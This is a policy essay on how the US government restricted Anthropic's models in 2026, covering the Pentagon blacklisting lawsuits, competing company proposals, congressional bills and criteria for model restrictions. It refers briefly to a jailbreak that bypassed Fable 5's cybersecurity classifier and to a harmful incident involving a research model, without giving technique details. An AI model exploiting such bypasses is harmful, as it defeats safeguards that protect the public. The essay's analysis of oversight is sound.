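A second opinion is still valuable. Suppose officials and an independent evaluator each use the weaker test from the earlier example, and their mistakes are unrelated. If officials act only when both tests raise the alarm, 77% of those alarms will be right, compared with 30% for one test alone, but they will catch only 64% of dangerous models. If they act when either test raises the alarm, they will catch 96%, but only 21% of the alarms will be right. A sensible rule would let either alarm trigger a short delay and require both for anything longer. The benefit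 shrinks if both teams rely on the same data from the developer.

The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes evaluation by research centres that the US government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities, already work with the agencies that run the benchmark, and take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The centres could check the NSA's classified work, which METR's staff could not do without security clearances. However, they would not see a developer's daily operations, and their review would take time that the agencies need.

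### What evaluators can settle

If METR's staff had already been at Anthropic on 12 June, they could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5, tried them on harder targets and repeated them on other companies' public models. Those tests would have done much to settle whether the bypass was narrow, and officials would have had less reason to distrust METR's answer than one from Amodei.

It would not have told them whether a China-linked group had got in, or how soon federal agencies could repair their own systems. METR also could not decide how much risk hospital patients should bear for the sake of Fable 5's users, or make OpenAI and Google follow the same rule as Anthropic. Doing these things requires secret intelligence, public authority or both. Evaluators can publish a warning, but if the developer ignores it, only a government can stop the release.

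*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group ARI, argues that there is no private market in independent checks yet, so the government must do the checking first and hand it over gradually. Even then, ARI wants the government to approve the evaluators and keep the power to step in when they fail. To do that, the government would need staff who can tell when an evaluator's report is wrong. If it cut CAISI because METR was doing the work, it would have nobody to ask when METR and Anthropic disagreed.

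## How could a power to block models be kept from misuse?

A government that knows enough to overrule a developer could still do so for bad reasons. Officials might restrict a model to punish a company that had criticised them, or to protect an established developer from a new one. If they kept their evidence secret, outsiders could not tell whether they had a better reason. Because hundreds of millions of people use these models to write and look things up, officials who can withdraw one have some power over what those people can find out.

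Anthropic has already accused the US government of punishing it for its opinions. One federal court agreed and another did not.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days from 24 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

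Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them. Their only justification for their three actions was a four-page memo, written after two of them. The main risk it described was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each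 new version first. The government stopped defending that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other developers' models. Lin thought Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had told it about their concerns beforehand.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains why the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. Anthropic could fall under that definition even if it meant well, because it shapes each new version of Claude in training. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company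 replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

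The Pentagon's blacklisting shows how easily officials can use a national security label in an argument about something else, which even by the majority's account was a contract. It differs from a ban on releasing a model, because the Pentagon is a customer and can buy from whomever it likes.

The two rulings differ largely because they apply different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in her case. A law on frontier models should therefore define the danger narrowly, because judges might not add limits that the law leaves out, especially in wartime. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic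 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Courts are also slow. Lin's final ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement, though she had temporarily blocked the measures in her case much earlier. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only eighteen days.

### Would Anthropic's own proposals shut out its rivals?

Developers can misuse a blocking power too, if they persuade the government to use it against their competitors. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller accuses Amodei of seeking this. He argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants, that limits on open models would push smaller firms out of the market, and that a ten-person start-up could never keep up with the paperwork. Economists call it regulatory capture when a company shapes rules in its own favour.

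Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt a ten-person start-up. They cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Miller's case is stronger for companies that have just crossed those thresholds. If the tests and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue from a challenger earning $500 million and 0.04% from an established developer earning $50 billion. The thresholds also leave a safety gap, because a company with $300 million in revenue and an $800 million research budget would be exempt however dangerous its model was. Anthropic accepts that the law may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do.

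The charge of self-interest also has some merit for open-weight models. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, an even-handed regulator would probably block open models more often than closed ones, and Anthropic would gain customers. That is a reason to check Anthropic's arguments carefully, but a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be right.

Companies could capture the system less visibly by helping to write the tests. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI develop its methods with developers, partly from measurements they supply. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of that proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Khan would still let companies contribute, since they have much of the expertise, but wants the methods published and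 validated by outsiders, with the public body deciding the final wording. Developers may also pick the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

### Power over what a model tells people

An official who can withdraw a model for being dangerous can also threaten to withdraw one because its answers are embarrassing. To avoid trouble, a company might then secretly train its model to give more favorable answers about the president, and users would never know why the answers had changed.

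Both courts in the Pentagon dispute accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy is protected speech, but the company's opinions differ from its models' answers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, free-speech groups that often disagree about regulation, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic.

The best protection is to limit the power to specific physical and technical dangers. Anthropic would limit it to Amodei's four areas, which include biological weapons and cyberattacks. An official could then not cite a model's answer about an election to justify an order, but could still cite cyber risk when the real objection was to the answer. Officials should therefore have to show evidence and publish both their orders and their informal requests, like the one about GPT-5.6 Sol.

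### Who would decide under each design?

Amodei wants the aviation-style power he proposes for blocking models to come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He presents this power as the second stage of a plan. The first stage was the disclosure laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois, from which it hoped legislators would learn which dangers needed stricter rules.

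The details are in the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter. Developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
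2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator found that its models, even with their safeguards, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas.

The agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek to restrict a model already in use.

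Anthropic then lists ways to limit the agency's power, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to sue the developer and let a court impose the penalty, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe were imminent. It would hold all equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast-track court review. Legislators might also forbid the agency to act on its own estimate of a model's risk, so that it could act only on the four violations. That last limit would make it much weaker than an aviation regulator, which decides for itself whether an aircraft is safe.

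OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further in limiting the government. Once CAISI had the staff, it would have to test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block anything. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

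This would prevent most of the abuses described above, because an agency that cannot stop a release has little to threaten anyone with. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. But she points out that a developer could release a model despite a published warning, and that suing after a pandemic would not undo it. The deadline makes this worse. If CAISI could test 12 models a year and developers submitted 20, 8 would be released untested, and more in a year when developers were moving faster. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead.

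Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, has set six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers alone do not set the safety standards.
- The standards are mandatory, and the government sets and enforces them.
- Frontier models pass a substantive evaluation, with public results.
- A clear procedure exists for pausing or prohibiting a dangerous model.
- Someone independent checks that developers comply.
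- The law overrides state laws only narrowly, and only if it is strong.

OpenAI's proposal fails the fourth condition. It probably fails the sixth as well, since OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's framework does better, but if legislators chose its lightest options, ARI might reject the resulting law.

| | June 2026 order | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's proposal | ARI's conditions |
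|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the risk? | Amazon, then the NSA | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI | The government at first, approved private assessors later |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary | An agency, or a court at its request | The developer | The government |
| By what standard? | A broad national security test | Four listed violations | None for blocking a release | A broken standard or a substantial risk to public safety |
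| How fast? | In an afternoon | At the speed of a court, with temporary measures in an emergency | By a deadline, after which the model can go out | Not specified |
| Who can appeal? | Anthropic, on narrow grounds | The developer, on a fast track | There is no order to appeal | Not specified, but the procedure must be "fair" |

None of these designs would prevent another order like June's if the Commerce Department could still use export controls for the same purpose. An official who found the new procedure too slow could send another letter. A law meant to limit abuse would have to forbid that use of export controls or apply the same limits to it.

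### When the evaluator is wrong

The hardest choice in Anthropic's list is whether to let the agency block a model on its own judgement. Requiring someone else to find a problem first would restrain an official who dislikes a company. But it would also stop the agency from acting when an evaluator with enough time, access and independence honestly misses a danger, even though the agency might have intelligence that the evaluator has never seen, such as evidence that a hostile state already has a working jailbreak.

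The second and third violations help a little, because the agency could reject a rushed or biased evaluation without estimating the risk itself. They would not have helped on 12 June. Amazon reported its bypass within three days of the launch, and Anthropic's framework does not require developers to report a new jailbreak or to re-evaluate the model when somebody finds one. Amazon could not have served as the independent evaluator either, because it is a large investor in Anthropic. The agency would at least need the power to order an urgent re-evaluation.

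If an agency can block models that the evaluator has cleared, someone must decide how many safe models it may stop for each dangerous one it catches. Suppose, as before, that 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that the evaluator and the agency both use the weaker test described earlier, with unrelated mistakes. Among the models that the evaluator had cleared, the agency would stop about 11 safe ones for each dangerous one it caught.

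If each wrongful stop lasted two weeks and cost $150 million, catching one dangerous model would cost about $1.6 billion, which is a low price for preventing a catastrophe. If each lasted a year at the same rate, it would cost about $42 billion, which might not be worth paying even before counting orders that officials issue in bad faith.

| What the agency may do on its own judgement | If the evaluator is wrong and the agency is right | If the agency is wrong or acting in bad faith |
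|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model stays available | The developer loses nothing |
| Block the model indefinitely | The model is off the market | The developer depends on a slow court case |
| Block it for two weeks, then persuade a court | The model is off the market if the evidence holds up | The developer loses two weeks |

The third option seems best. Anthropic's framework already includes temporary measures that lapse unless a court upholds them, so legislators would only need to let the agency impose those measures, and nothing longer, on its own judgement. They would also have to restrict renewals, since an agency could otherwise keep a model offline for a year by imposing a two-week block 26 times. A judge cannot easily tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one, but could order the evaluator to repeat its tests using the agency's evidence.

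For an open-weight model, the agency would have to act before the release.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not adopted any of these designs. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None was law by 4 December, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

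Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it would fail ARI's second condition. Without a fixed standard, an agency that can block models also has more room to favour some companies over others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which puts the burden on the developer and means officials could harm a company simply by being slow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

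These proposals differ in how well they cover models that stay inside the company, like the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. A requirement for approval before release, such as MONITOR's, does not by itself cover a model that nobody plans to release. Evaluators working inside the company, as under the SAFE AI Act, could examine it. Anthropic would require developers to include "substantially riskier" internal models in their risk reports, and OpenAI would have outside assessors regularly examine powerful internal ones. Both companies' approaches depend partly on the developer recognising how risky its model is, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

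The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let CISA order frontier developers to build mechanisms to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion piece, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compares this to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the NSA developed in 1993 that guaranteed the government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others abuse that access. The article also objects that CISA would have too much discretion over what counts as a risk, and that foreign governments would avoid American AI agents that Washington could turn off.

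The comparison with the chip is weak for models that their developers host, since Anthropic needed only a few hours to shut down Fable 5. It is stronger for copies that run on a customer's own systems, such as a power company's, where a new remote switch would give attackers another target. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic partly because it feared the company had such a switch.

The article's most damaging criticism is that the draft bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack happened during a structured test, so the bill might not cover the incident that did most to prompt it.

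### Six tests for a restriction

The court rulings and the proposals suggest six tests that an outsider could apply to any order against a model, whichever law it relies on. The table applies them to the June order.

| Test | What it requires | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | A written explanation of the danger | Failed: the letter cited legal provisions but gave no specifics |
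| Shared evidence | The developer sees the evidence and can answer it | Partly met: Anthropic had Amazon's report, but not whatever else officials knew |
| Equal treatment | The same rule for equivalent models | Disputed, and probably failed |
| Mildest sufficient measure | Nothing harsher than the danger requires | Failed |
| An end date | The order lapses unless officials renew it with reasons | Failed: it had no end date |
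| Review | Someone independent can overturn it in time to matter | Failed in practice: the controls ended before any court ruled |

Officials would reply that they had to act quickly. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that when a panel of judges heard the Pentagon's case in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, gave this as the reason for not choosing a less intrusive measure. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying from the company. Urgency can justify acting before a full hearing, but it cannot justify leaving out the reasons or the end date, which take only a few sentences to write.

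Officials restricted both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they treated Anthropic more harshly. OpenAI got a request to delay GPT-5.6 Sol and kept about 20 customers for it, while Anthropic got an order and lost all the customers for its model. GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale throughout. The harsher treatment was fair only if the bypass had given people Mythos's abilities, which officials never showed.

The order's worst failing was that it was harsher than necessary. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although Amazon's bypass concerned Fable 5 and gave no reason to take Mythos 5 away from the vetted partners who were its only users. The suspicion about a China-linked group might have been a reason, if officials had raised it with Anthropic. For Fable 5, the government could have told Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until it had repaired the classifier, which would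 have let users keep Fable 5 for everything else.

None of the tests can reveal a motive. Sacks has denied that the June order was connected to earlier quarrels, and nobody has disproved this. Lin could rule on the Pentagon's motives because she had its emails, its memo and the president's posts. An official who kept quiet about wanting revenge would be much harder to catch, but could do much less harm under these rules.

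Lutnick could have met the tests that same Friday with a slightly longer letter. He would have described the bypass, attached any evidence that was not secret, and ordered Anthropic to stop Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity requests for 14 days. He would also have given Anthropic a weekend to reply, promised the same treatment for any model that failed the same test, and named a judge or panel to hear an objection within those 14 days. If the NSA had then shown that the bypass worked on harder targets, officials could have renewed the order on 26 June, the day they began to lift the actual one.
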